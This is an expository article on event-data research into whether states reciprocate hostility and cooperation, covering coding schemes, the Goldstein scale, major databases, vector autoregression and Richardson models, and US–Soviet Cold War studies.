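# Do States Answer in Kind? Event-Data Evidence on Reciprocity in Conflict and Cooperation

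## What reciprocity means and how events become data

Reciprocity in international relations means answering another state's hostility with hostility and its cooperation with cooperation. A government reciprocates when it expels a neighbour's diplomats in response to an expulsion, or cuts a tariff after the other side has cut one. Since the 1960s political scientists have tried to measure how regularly states behave this way. They mainly use event data, which are dated records of who did what to whom, extracted by coders or computer programs from news reports and histories. Researchers score each act for how hostile or friendly it was, which gives them two series for every dyad (a pair of states), one for what A did to B and one for what B did to A. They then check whether changes in one series follow changes in the other. The answer matters for forecasting how a government would react to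 sanctions, a raid on a nuclear site or an attack on its AI projects.

Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, reviewed half a century of research on reciprocity and judged the subject "well studied but incompletely grasped". This is partly because answering "in kind" can refer to several different quantities, so two studies of the same pair of states can reach opposite conclusions if they measure different ones.

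- Sign. Hostility may bring hostility, but a state can also give an inverse response, becoming more cooperative after hostility or more hostile after cooperation. Some authors call this bullying.
- Strength. The response coefficient is the estimated change in one state's behaviour for a one-unit change in what it recently received. At 1 a state returns everything it gets; at 0.2 it returns a fifth.
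- Speed. A reply may come the next day or months later. Temporal aggregation, the adding up of events by week, month or year, limits how finely anyone can tell.
- Symmetry. A may respond to B much more than B responds to A, which is why researchers work with directed dyads, counting only what one state does to the other.
- Tolerance threshold. Below some level of incoming hostility a state is unlikely to retaliate. An average coefficient blurs this, because a state that ignores nine provocations and hits back hard at the tenth can look like one that answers all ten mildly.

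The sign of a response needs the most care, because one state's conduct can statistically influence another's in either direction. Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting reciprocity at global scale*, tested whether they could reconstruct one state's conduct from the record of another's. They warn that success in this test is not enough to show reciprocity, because A's cooperation could be driving B's hostility.

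Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, also distinguished between specific and diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when two governments trade tariff cuts. In diffuse reciprocity, a state behaves well toward a group of others out of a broad sense of obligation, without demanding that each partner repay each favour immediately and equally. Event data suit specific reciprocity better because its exchanges have named partners and dates. A favour returned years later, or by a third state, looks like no response in a dyadic series.

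### Tit for tat and Zinnes's puzzle

Reciprocity attracts attention because no world government enforces promises between states. As Keohane put it, whatever produces cooperation among them has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. A state that treats others as they treat it punishes cheating and rewards good conduct without a judge.

Game theorists study the idea through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Repeating the game changes the calculation because a player can punish a defection in a later round. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of the repeated game, using strategies submitted by game theorists. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, won in a field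 of 15. Axelrod circulated the results and opened a second round to the public, and tit for tat won again in a field of 63. It also did well against people. In a 1971 experiment that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, teams of students cooperated more with an opponent who played tit for tat than with one who answered each defection with two, and more than with conciliatory opponents who stopped retaliating after two or three rounds.

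Two players who both follow tit for tat can also get trapped in defection, because each copies the other's last hostile move and neither has a reason to stop. This is about the simplest model of a conflict spiral. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations of 1939 had already described rivals reacting to each other's weapons. Forgiveness helps against some opponents but hurts badly against others. A variant of tit for tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in the second.

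Dina Zinnes argued in 1980 that reciprocity does well in theory and in the laboratory, but that the evidence that states practise it is mixed. Either governments do not reciprocate much, for reasons the games leave out, or they do and the measurements miss it.

Two states' actions can also correlate without reciprocity. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, scored Iran's acts toward Iraq and Iraq's toward Iran from 1979 to 1997 and found that the two series correlate at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reciprocity could explain this, but so could inertia, the tendency of a state to go on treating another as it did in the last period. Two countries at war for eight years produce two hostile series even if neither responds to the other's latest move. Another possible explanation is a common shock, such as a ceasefire brokered by outsiders that improves both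 series in the same week. Anticipation is harder to deal with. A government that expects an attack may mobilise first, so that its response is dated earlier than the act it answers. And if both sides are certain of retaliation, neither may start anything, so strong reciprocity can leave no events to count.

### From a news sentence to a number

Schrodt and Gerner illustrate coding with news reports from the weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 23 July, Reuters reported that "Iraqi newspapers denounced Kuwait's foreign minister as a U.S. agent Monday". A coder records the date, Iraq as the actor, Kuwait as the target, and the type of act. The World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) coding scheme has 63 specific types of act, and this one falls under code 122, "denounce; denigrate; abuse". The finished record is 900723 IRQ KUW 122. It omits the rest of the sentence, including the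 reference to the United States, and it relies on the coder's judgement that newspapers in Saddam Hussein's Iraq count as Iraq.

Schein, Zhou and colleagues (2016) write the general form of an event as "country i took action a toward country j at time t" in *Bayesian Poisson Tucker Decomposition for Learning the Structure of International Relations*. They point out that a table with a cell for every such combination is mostly empty. Most pairs of states have nothing to code in most weeks, and a researcher has to decide whether an empty week reflects indifference or a lack of reporting.

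To get from codes to a series, researchers need a number for each act. The usual one is the Goldstein scale. Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, derived it from the judgements of a small panel of international relations faculty. The full list, reproduced in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, runs from −10.0 for a military attack to +8.3 for extending military assistance. A denunciation is worth −3.4, a formal complaint −2.4, a meeting +1.0 and a substantive agreement +6.5. For the last seven days of the Kuwait crisis, the sample of coded reports looks like this:

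| Date (1990) | Actor | Target | WEIS code | Goldstein value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 160, warn | −3.0 |
| 31 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 182, mobilise forces | −7.6 |
| 1 August | Kuwait | Iraq | 112, refuse | −4.0 |
| 2 August | Iraq | Kuwait | 223, use military force | −10.0 |

Net cooperation is the weighted sum of cooperative acts minus the weighted sum of hostile acts in a period. Hostile acts already have negative values on this scale, so the score for each direction is the sum of its values. Iraq's score toward Kuwait is −3.0 − 7.6 − 10.0 = −20.6, and Kuwait's score toward Iraq is −4.0. The sample's only Iraqi act toward Kuwait in the previous seven days is the denunciation, so Iraq's weekly score fell from −3.4 to −20.6.

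The fall is in the right direction, but adding up the scores has odd results. Three denunciations (−10.2) outweigh an invasion (−10.0), and ten meetings cancel an invasion. Weekly totals also hide the order of events. Kuwait's refusal came the day before the invasion, but a researcher who saw only −20.6 and −4.0 could mistake it for a muted reply. Schrodt and Gerner note that although the invasion is a single record, it set off many denunciations and comments from other governments, so the crisis stands out clearly in the data as a whole. That is good enough for finding crises, but less useful for learning what the victim did in return.

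How heavily a war counts relative to a threat depends on the scale. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), a rival collection, weights full-scale war at 102 and verbal threats, warnings, demands and accusations at 16, a ratio of more than six to one. On Goldstein's scale, an attack equals about four and a half criticisms, or fewer than one and a half explicit threats of force. Schrodt and Gerner argue that very different scales often lead to similar results, because much of the variation in event data comes from whether anything happened at all. Goldstein reran several earlier studies of great-power reciprocity with his new values and found only a slight increase in statistical significance. Both points give some reason to trust the sign of an estimated response, but less reason to trust its strength, because a response coefficient is in the units of the scale.

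### The collections and their fate

Charles McClelland began WEIS in the 1960s, using the *New York Times* as its source. Its public files hold about 90,000 events for 1966 to 1977. Edward Azar's COPDAB draws on more than 70 sources and holds about 350,000 international events for 1948 to 1978, each scored on a 15-point scale. The two collections overlap less than one would hope because their sources differ.

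Human coders, mostly students, did this early work. In the 1990s the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), the project behind Schrodt and Gerner's handbook, replaced them with a program that matched phrases in the first sentence of each Reuters report against dictionaries of actors and acts. In 2002, a new coding scheme, Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO), made the WEIS categories more precise, especially on mediation. Two very large machine-coded collections then adopted it. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) served research for the US government and was released publicly at regular intervals from 2015 to 2023 (Schrodt 2023). The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) has broader coverage and collects far more reports.

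Of these, only GDELT was still running in 2026. Leetaru (2026) announced several new GDELT products that March in *soft launch of two new daily trend analysis reports*. A separate commercial service, GDELT Cloud, recodes GDELT's stream of articles under its own extension of CAMEO, but its continuous record starts on 1 March 2026, too recently for most time-series work.

POLECAT, the designated successor to ICEWS, uses a machine-learning coder and a simpler scheme called PLOVER. *POLECAT Documentation* describes millions of events from 2018 onward, drawn from more than a thousand sources in seven languages. Updates stopped in 2024, according to Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026) in *GENOME*. Their employer, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), filled the gap with an in-house collection, EDGAR. The HCSS dashboard uses POLECAT data to the end of 2023 and EDGAR data from 2024 (*GINA Information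 Methodological Notes*, 2026).

The newest collections use language models to code events. GENOME, the method of Dell'Orto and Kommandeur, applies them to newswire text and adds two features that researchers studying reciprocity have long lacked. It records a third party as well as an actor and a target, which should help with triangular responses, where a state changes its behaviour towards one country after another country acts. It also dates events by when they happened instead of when a newspaper reported them. Over five months of overlap, GENOME closely matched POLECAT on conflict but picked up much more cooperation, especially low-level verbal diplomacy. A study that used POLECAT to test whether states return friendly gestures would therefore have missed many of them. HCSS planned a public platform for later in 2026.

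In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, Fan (2026) asked a language model with web search to list the consequential events between two countries in a given year, then code and score them. The resulting dataset contains 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024, each involving at least one of 24 major nations.

### How far to trust the records

Event data track real violence. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, a human rights centre in Jerusalem kept its own count of Palestinians shot dead by Israeli soldiers and settlers. Schrodt and Gerner compared this count with their monthly scores from Reuters reports. In months with more deaths, net cooperation tended to be lower both from Israel toward the Palestinians (a correlation of −0.51) and from the Palestinians toward Israel (−0.47). Trained human coders give a report the same code 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The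 serious problems arise before coding, in what reporters write down and how they describe it.

News coverage of events is very uneven. When Schrodt and Gerner coded only the first sentences of Reuters stories about the Persian Gulf, they found 6 Saudi acts toward the United Arab Emirates in about ten years. The full text of the same stories contained 200. In West Africa, a colleague of theirs could almost reconstruct the travels of individual correspondents from the bursts of events in one capital after another. This is a worse problem for measuring reciprocity than random noise, because reported acts in both directions of a dyad fall when a correspondent leaves and rise when one arrives, so coverage alone can make the two series move together. Frank and colleagues tested their own results against biased sampling by keeping only a random share of one class of event, such as verbal conflict,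 and recalculating. Removing half of the events in a class changed their measure of shared influence between two countries by a median of 0.03. However, this test does not cover the non-random gaps that correspondents' movements create.

Several Reuters stories often lead with the same clash. Schrodt and Gerner found this duplication to be a more common problem than leads omitting an important event. A program that fails to merge the stories counts the clash several times, and it overcounts the most newsworthy events the most.

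Joint acts make cooperation look more reciprocal than it is. WEIS has one code for paying a visit (+1.9) and another for receiving one (+2.8), so a single trip by a foreign minister can enter both countries' series in the same week even if neither was responding to the other. Meetings and agreements can also be counted twice. In the Kansas data for 1982 to 1992, consultations make up 35 per cent of American acts toward Israel and 36 per cent of Israeli acts toward the United States, about what one would expect if most were the same meetings recorded once for each country. A match between two cooperative series within the same period is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity, and a change that follows in a later period is better evidence.

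News reporting can create apparent reciprocity, because a full story tends to present the other side and so may include an answering act that would otherwise have gone unreported. In the Gulf data, 12 of 15 dyads show a stronger correlation between the two directions in full stories than in first sentences. The correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.71 for Iran and Kuwait, and from 0.53 to 0.73 for Saudi Arabia and the United States. Schrodt and Gerner concede that some of this may be artificial, but note that full stories also contain real secondary events. They expected monthly totals to reduce the artefact, which seems optimistic because an act and an answer reported in the same story usually fall in the same month. Reporting can also hide reciprocity. Many Reuters reports from Lebanon relied on Israeli sources and opened with an Israeli raid, leaving out any return fire, so part of the asymmetry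 between Israeli and Palestinian acts in the data comes from the reporting.

Coding programs also attribute acts to the wrong actor. In the Kansas series, the largest hostile act by Saudi Arabia against the United States is the 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers, a housing complex for American forces. The data did not distinguish militants from the Saudi state, so the program coded a terrorist attack on Saudi soil as a Saudi attack on an ally.

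Event data are drawn from open press reports, so they omit secret acts such as undetected sabotage, private warnings and back-channel concessions. As a result, a government that answers an open strike covertly appears restrained, and one that answers a covert strike openly appears to have attacked without provocation. Lists of cyber incidents fill only part of this gap.

### Four databases against documented conflicts

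Fan provides the most direct recent check on how well the scores follow known events. It starts with events that other scholars had already dated. The hostile ones are wars, militarised disputes, sanctions and broken diplomatic relations, and the friendly ones are new alliances, trade agreements, embassies and lifted sanctions. It then compares the annual average Goldstein score across the same 34,412 dyad-years in four databases: Fan's own, ICEWS, GDELT and Phoenix (another machine-coded collection from news archives). The regression compares each pair of countries with its own usual level and removes anything specific to either country in that year. The coefficients are in Goldstein points, with standard errors in brackets. The middle columns come from a related sample of 2,038 documented events between 1995 and 2018.

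| Database | Events recorded per documented year (mean) | Documented events with a match in the right direction | Score difference in conflict years | Score difference in cooperation years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan's language-model database | 3.0 | 91.7% | −1.467 (0.179) | +0.475 (0.112) |
| ICEWS | 371.7 | 86.9% | −0.475 (0.078) | +0.194 (0.060) |
| GDELT | 4,083.0 | 97.2% | −0.120 (0.054) | +0.033 (0.051) |
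| Phoenix | 61.3 | 79.4% | −0.295 (0.084) | −0.133 (0.096) |

GDELT misses almost no events, but its average score barely changes. The high match rate means little because a dyad with thousands of records a year would almost certainly include at least one hostile act. The average barely changes because routine statements and visits far outnumber the few grave acts. In years of documented cooperation, the GDELT score does not change detectably, and the Phoenix estimate has the wrong sign, though it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ICEWS and Phoenix find events involving richer countries more often than events involving poorer ones, and their match rates fall by about 4 and 10 percentage points a decade, respectively.

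These figures do not apply directly to studies of reciprocity, most of which use weekly or monthly sums of events instead of averages. Sums have a similar weakness. When Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, the United States accused and rebuffed Israel unusually often, but steady consultations offset part of this change in the Kansas data. If the record of incoming hostility is this noisy, the response coefficient will tend to be too small, while shared coverage and joint acts raise it, and there is no way to say in general which error is larger.

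Fan's own database does best in the comparison, and there are reasons to believe the result. In an audit of 200 dyad-years, annual scores from trained coders who had not seen the model's output correlated with the model's scores at 0.80, compared with 0.76 between coders. The audit found only three invented events among 856. Scores from four language models on the same 300 dyad-years agreed at 0.88. However, the benchmark consists of well-known events that scholars had already listed, which are the ones a model with web search is most likely to find.

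The bigger obstacle to measuring reciprocity is that the comparison uses undirected dyads, which combine both countries' acts in one score. For example, the six events that the model lists for the United States and Russia in 2022 average −4.2, which is a fair summary of a terrible year in their relations. The five hostile events are all American acts, including military aid to Ukraine, sanctions and a vote to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. The sixth is a prisoner exchange. Because the list contains no separate Russian act toward the United States, it cannot be used to measure reciprocity between the two countries.

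## Estimating a response from two series of events

To estimate a response, researchers write one equation for each state and let its behaviour depend partly on what the other state has just done. Richardson's arms-race equations have this form. Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In the version that Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out, x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow:

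dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction term, ky, makes the first country arm faster the more arms its rival has. The fatigue term, −ax, slows its arming the more arms it already has, because they are a burden. The grievance term, g, is a constant push to arm, however many arms either side has. The second equation has the same terms for the other country. If the product of the fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients (ab > kl), both countries settle at some level of arms. If not, the arms race runs away. Richardson thought a runaway race could lead to war, though as Smith notes, it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson described the equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

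Richardson tested his arms-race equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, and he took this as support. But it could also have grown exponentially because of domestic pressures in each country, or because both alliances were reacting to someone else. A better test has to separate a state's response to its rival's past actions from the effect of its own past actions.

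### From Richardson to a vector autoregression

Event data are grouped by day, week or month, so researchers replace the rate of growth with the change from one period to the next. Richardson's first equation becomes x(t) = (1 − a)x(t−1) + ky(t−1) + g, where 1 − a is inertia and k is the response coefficient. Smith points out that the "fatigue" coefficient, a, could measure how quickly a government moves toward the forces it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy changes course, rather than exhaustion, without changing the equation.

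Adding an error term for everything unexpected gives a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that explain each series by the recent past of all of them. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, trace its use in macroeconomics to a 1980 article by Christopher Sims. Researchers can fit each equation by ordinary least squares and include several past periods, or lags, instead of one.

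Suppose the estimates for states A and B are as follows, with A(t) and B(t) standing for each state's net cooperation toward the other, measured from its usual level so that the constants drop out:

A(t) = 0.5A(t−1) + 0.2B(t−1)

B(t) = 0.4B(t−1) + 0.3A(t−1)

A then commits an unexpected hostile act worth −10, the value of a military attack on Goldstein's scale, and nothing else unexpected happens. In period 1, A's score is 0.5 × −10 = −5 and B's is 0.3 × −10 = −3. In period 2, A's score is (0.5 × −5) + (0.2 × −3) = −3.1 and B's is (0.4 × −3) + (0.3 × −5) = −2.7. The path both series follow after the act is called the impulse response.

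| Period | A toward B | B toward A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | −3 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| 3 | −2.09 | −2.01 |
| 4 and after | −4.81 | −4.79 |
| Total | −25 | −12.5 |

B's response coefficient is only 0.3, but B returns half of the hostility it receives over the whole exchange because its inertia prolongs each reply. Most of A's continuing hostility does not depend on B. *Vector Autoregressions* (Whelan, 2025) explains that a shock to a single series with inertia ρ fades as ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If A ignored B, its scores would be −10, −5, −2.5 and so on, for a total of −20. The remaining −5 in A's total is its response to B's replies.

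### When an exchange becomes a spiral

The exchange in the table dies out. To see why without calculating every period, one can find the eigenvalues of the two equations, which are the factors by which particular mixtures of the two series multiply themselves each period. Here they solve λ² − 0.9λ + 0.14 = 0, which gives 0.7 and 0.2. The full path is:

A(t) = −6(0.7)ᵗ − 4(0.2)ᵗ

B(t) = −6(0.7)ᵗ + 6(0.2)ᵗ

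The 0.2 part almost vanishes within three periods. After that, the two states are about equally hostile, and each loses 30 per cent of its hostility every period. Someone who began watching in period 3 could not tell from the scores that A started it.

If the largest eigenvalue were above 1, the exchange would be a spiral, with each round worse than the last. When response coefficients are positive and each state's inertia lies between 0 and 1, the exchange dies out under the same condition as Richardson's, which is that one minus A's inertia, times one minus B's, exceeds the product of the two response coefficients. In the example, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 is well above 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Raising both response coefficients to 0.6 would produce a spiral, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1.05. Raising both inertias to 0.8 and leaving the responses alone would also produce one. Each state would then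 return less than a third of what it had just received, yet their hostility would grow by about 4 per cent a period. Low response coefficients alone therefore do not rule out a spiral. Pure tit for tat, with no inertia and a response coefficient of 1 on each side, is exactly on the boundary, and the −10 passes back and forth unchanged for ever.

All of this assumes that states react to how hostile the other side is, but they may react to whether it is getting more hostile. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, rewrote the model this way and found that the exchange settles down whenever both states return less than they receive, however slowly their own hostility fades. The two versions can therefore give opposite forecasts for the same pair of states if both react mildly and their hostility fades slowly.

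### Testing whether one state's past predicts the other's future

The usual test for a response is Granger causality. The researcher estimates B's equation with and without A's past acts. If including them improves the prediction of B's behaviour by more than chance would explain, A "Granger-causes" B. In the example, this means testing whether the 0.3 is distinguishable from zero.

A Granger causality test shows whether one series helps predict another, but prediction does not establish causation. An evacuation of embassy families, for example, may help predict a war without causing it. The test also ignores the sign of the response, so researchers need the impulse response to distinguish retaliation from an inverse response. Among the alternatives, error-correction models suit series that drift but keep a stable long-run relationship, and convergent cross mapping does not assume linear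 equations.

Beckmann and colleagues applied the test to Ethiopia and Eritrea, using daily Goldstein scores from GDELT for the war of 1998 to 2000 and about three years on either side. Before, during and after the war, each side's past acts helped to predict the other's, as we would expect from reciprocity. The researchers also measured each side's accumulated hostility by a running total of its scores. Richardson's fatigue term implies that this total should help to predict the side's own later acts, but it did not in any of the three periods. Beckmann and colleagues considered whether the scores were a bad measure but thought it more likely that the model was wrong. It is hard to be so confident, since an undiscounted total gives an act from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's. Smith points out that any such test combines the theory with choices about measures and timing, so a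 failure does not show which is at fault.

### Who moved first within a period

In the worked example, only A did anything unexpected in period 0. Suppose instead that the periods are months, and that in months when A is 10 points more hostile than the equations predict, B is on average 5 points more hostile than predicted. We cannot tell from monthly totals whether B retaliated against A within the month, A retaliated against B, or some outside event made both more hostile.

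A common way around this is to assume an order. If A always moves first, the whole overlap counts as B's quick reply. An act of −10 by A then comes with an immediate −5 from B, and B's total response grows to −22.9. If B always moves first, the overlap counts as A's reply to B, and B's total response to A's own act is −12.5, as before. One estimate is nearly twice the other, though the data and the four coefficients are the same. Stock and Watson complain that economists far too often make up a theory to justify whichever order is convenient. A careful study of two states would report estimates for both orders, or use periods short enough for the overlap to be small.

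### Days, months and years

Temporal aggregation determines how much of an exchange falls within a single period. If the periods in the example are weeks and A acts early in January, the exchange is practically over by December. The yearly totals are −25 and −12.5, and the next year's are zero. A yearly VAR would find no response from one year to the next, only a correlation within the year, which cannot show who moved first.

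The same behavior by B can produce different monthly totals, depending on when in the month A acts. With four-week months, if A acts in the first week, the first month's totals are −20.2 for A and −7.7 for B, and B's total for the second month is −3.6, so B seems to return less than a fifth of what it received the month before. If A acts in the last week, the first month's totals are −10 for A and 0 for B, and B's total for the second month is −9.1, so B seems to return nine-tenths.

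*Systematic sampling, temporal aggregation, and the study of political relationships* (Freeman 1989) traces part of the debate about superpower rivalry to some researchers' use of highly aggregated measures of American and Soviet behaviour. *Time Series Intervals and Statistical Inference* (Shellman 2004) examines how the choice of period affects VAR coefficients, their significance, Granger tests and impulse responses, and concludes that political scientists should be wary of all of them. Periods still range from a day to a year in the event-data studies surveyed in *Working with Event Data* (Yonamine 2012). The survey lists Goldstein's 1991 study of the superpowers under days, weeks and months, and using several periods in this way makes it possible to check whether a finding holds when the period changes.

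Using the shortest period available creates its own problems. A daily series consists largely of zeros, so a few eventful days drive the estimates. A VAR with one daily lag also captures a direct reply only if it comes the next day. Allowing for replies up to 30 days later requires 122 coefficients, including the constants, compared with 6 for a single monthly lag. Even then, replies that come after irregular delays can bias the result. Dating errors also matter more. If a newspaper reports A's raid a day late, B's retaliation can appear to come first. Cook and Weidmann (2022) make a similar argument in *Race to the bottom*, mainly about geographical units, that finer scales reduce the bias from aggregation but raise the risk of misclassifying what happened.

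Yonamine notes that some researchers keep cooperative and hostile acts in separate series because they can cancel each other in a net score. Others arrange events as moves and turns rather than by calendar time, which preserves the order of an exchange but does not measure its speed. Freeman advised working out the natural time unit of the theory and then checking the result at other levels of aggregation. That unit might be days for a border clash and months for a trade dispute.

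### What a causal reading assumes

Even with a well-chosen period, a response coefficient shows only that B's behaviour tends to follow A's. Interpreting this as B responding to A assumes that no third state is influencing both series. If a third state provokes A this month and B the next, A's hostility will predict B's although neither is reacting to the other. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, criticised most earlier studies of great-power behaviour for looking only at the superpowers and neglecting China.

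Leaving out a third state can also hide a spiral. Suppose three states each have a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.6 toward each of the others. Any two of them alone would reach a stable level of arms, because 1 × 1 exceeds 0.6 × 0.6. But if all three are armed to the level x, each adds 1.2x in reaction to its two rivals and loses only x to fatigue, so all three keep arming. Including the third state addresses this problem, but it raises the number of series from two to six, one for each direction of each dyad. With four lags and a constant in each equation, the number of coefficients rises from 18 to 150, and few event series contain enough information to estimate that many well.

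Common shocks need not involve another government. In the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, the rainy season made it hard to move motorised troops, so it could reduce fighting by both armies at once. If one army stopped a few days before the other, a VAR would wrongly count the second army's pause as a response to the first's.

The coefficients also have to stay the same throughout the period studied. Smith, who had reviewed the evidence on military spending with Paul Dunne, reports that India and Pakistan seemed to follow a fairly stable action–reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, which then broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Coefficients averaged over such a break may describe neither period. Stock and Watson add that if people's behaviour depends on what they expect a government to do, a change in the government's policy will change the coefficients too. This matters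 a great deal for forecasting, because estimates from decades in which A never struck B's territory may be a poor guide to what B would do if A began to.

The hardest assumption to defend is that states do not act in anticipation of each other. Economists faced a similar problem when early VARs showed inflation rising after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates, the opposite of what a rate rise should do. Sims argued that the Fed had raised rates because it expected inflation, using information that the equations left out. Likewise, if B mobilises because it expects an attack, A's attack will appear in a VAR as a response to the mobilisation.

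Economists have increasingly tried to avoid these problems by looking for outside events that are as good as random, which Stock and Watson (2018) call external instruments in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics*. For two states, a researcher would need an event that changed how A treated B but could not have affected B's behaviour in any other way. Such events are hard to find, because most things that make a government more hostile to a rival are also visible to the rival.

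## US–Soviet relations in the Cold War

Most event-data research on reciprocity concerns the great powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union. *Event Data in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Schrodt 1993) uses COPDAB data to trace American behaviour toward the Soviet Union, which was hostile throughout 1948–62 and roughly neutral from the Cuban missile crisis until 1970. It then rose and fell with détente, the relaxation of tension under President Nixon, turning positive only in 1971 and peaking around his resignation in 1974. Soviet behaviour went through similar phases. Inertia alone could produce that match, so researchers have had to estimate how much each state responds to the other after accounting for inertia.

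### Why the early studies disagreed

Early studies of whether the United States and the Soviet Union reciprocated each other's behavior reached conflicting conclusions. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman grouped these studies by result in a table that Crescenzi and colleagues reproduce. Some of the studies also cover China.

| Result | Superpower studies | Studies of other states |
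|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity as a general norm | Hopmann 1972; Hopmann and King 1976; Hopmann and Smith 1977; Ward 1982 | Milstein 1972; Wilkenfeld and colleagues 1972; Burrowes and Garriga-Pico 1974; McCormick 1975; Ward 1982 |
| Reciprocity among some states | Hybel and Robertson 1978; Freeman 1983; Ward 1984; Dixon 1985, 1986 | Moll 1974; Rattinger 1976 |
| No reciprocity | Hollist 1977; Ostrom 1977; Cusack and Ward 1981; Majeski and Jones 1981 | Duncan and Siverson 1975; Rattinger 1975 |

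The superpower studies split evenly, and Michael Ward's work appears under all three results, probably because his studies measured different things. His 1981 article with Thomas Cusack, which found no reciprocity, is about military spending. The 1982 article is about cooperation and conflict in foreign policy generally, and the 1984 article is about the arms race. Majeski and Jones, who also found no reciprocity, modelled arms races too. Governments set defence budgets about once a year and take years to build weapons, so a state could answer every hostile speech within a week without this showing in its spending.

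Zinnes cited thirteen of the studies in the table when she called the evidence mixed. Seven of them found reciprocity as a general norm and four found none, so the evidence already leaned toward reciprocity in 1980, although this count ignores the studies' quality.

Studies that do use events can still disagree because their collections differ. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, extended COPDAB to 1989 and compared its monthly scores with those from WEIS. Between January 1966 and June 1989, the two collections' scores correlate at only 0.45 for Soviet net cooperation toward the United States and 0.48 for American net cooperation, so each collection accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. COPDAB and WEIS use different sources as well as different scales.

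Findings also depend on how much time a model allows for a reply. The Soviet Union boycotted the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics in response to the American boycott of the 1980 Moscow Games, but a model limited to replies within a few months cannot connect the two. In a three-country study, Rajmaira and Ward (1990) found little short-term response and put more weight on inertia and long-run norms.

### What counts as a reply

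Ward's 1982 study treated cooperation and hostility separately to test whether states respond to each in kind or to a mixture of both. As Crescenzi and colleagues summarise it, the results favoured responses in kind. Ward also distinguished immediate reaction from institutional memory, the carry-over from earlier periods, and found that both affected later behaviour. Hostility was more routine than cooperation, and the long-term memory of it was stronger. The Soviet Union was more likely to respond unequally to hostility, while the United States was more forgiving.

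Differences in how long the effects of hostile and cooperative acts last can matter more than differences in how strongly states react to them. Suppose that 80 per cent of a hostile act's effect carries over from each period to the next, but only 50 per cent of a cooperative act's. An accusation scored at −1 then adds up to −5 over time, and a concession scored at +1 adds up to +2. It would take two and a half concessions to offset one accusation, even if both sides responded to each in exact proportion.

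William Dixon (1986) tested whether states reply to each other in the same issue area. He could do this because COPDAB labels each event as military, economic, diplomatic or one of five other types. He compared a model of "multiple symmetry", in which a state answers a military challenge with a military act and an economic one with an economic act, with a model of "issue linkage", in which the answer can come in any area. He used two-stage least squares, which suits behaviours that influence each other within the same period. It first predicts each side's behaviour from other variables, then uses only the predicted part to estimate the other side's response.

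Both countries tended to answer political acts with political acts, but for the United States, linkage between issues explained more in military and cultural matters. A study confined to military events could therefore have missed part of the American response to a Soviet military move. That is a reason to add all events into one score, even though events can then cancel each other out, a problem Ward's approach avoids.

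A state's reply can also depend on how its own recent behaviour compares with its rival's. *Testing Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War* (Patchen and Bogumil, 1995) compared three models. In simple reciprocity, a state responds to its rival's latest behaviour. In trend reciprocity, it responds to whether that behaviour is improving or worsening. In comparative reciprocity, it responds to the gap between the rival's recent behaviour and its own.

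These models can give opposite predictions for the same month. If the Soviet score fell from 0 to −2 while the American score stayed at −6, the simple and trend models would both predict American hostility, because Soviet behaviour was hostile and getting worse. The comparative model would predict that the United States would soften, because the Soviet Union was still less hostile than the United States.

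The simplest way to write comparative reciprocity is to let A close a fraction c of the gap each period:

A(t) − A(t−1) = c[B(t−1) − A(t−1)]

Rearranging gives A(t) = (1 − c)A(t−1) + cB(t−1), a VAR equation in which inertia and the response coefficient add up to 1. If both states follow it with c = 0.25, and A starts at −10 and B at 0, they move to −7.5 and −2.5, then to −6.25 and −3.75. They eventually settle at −5 each and remain equally hostile to each other.

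Patchen and Bogumil found the most support for the comparative model, but that support was limited. The three models' results for particular years seldom matched. Reciprocity was not robust in US–Soviet relations, and it tended to appear at times of high tension. If so, an average over the whole Cold War will understate how strongly a superpower reciprocated in a crisis and overstate it for a quiet year.

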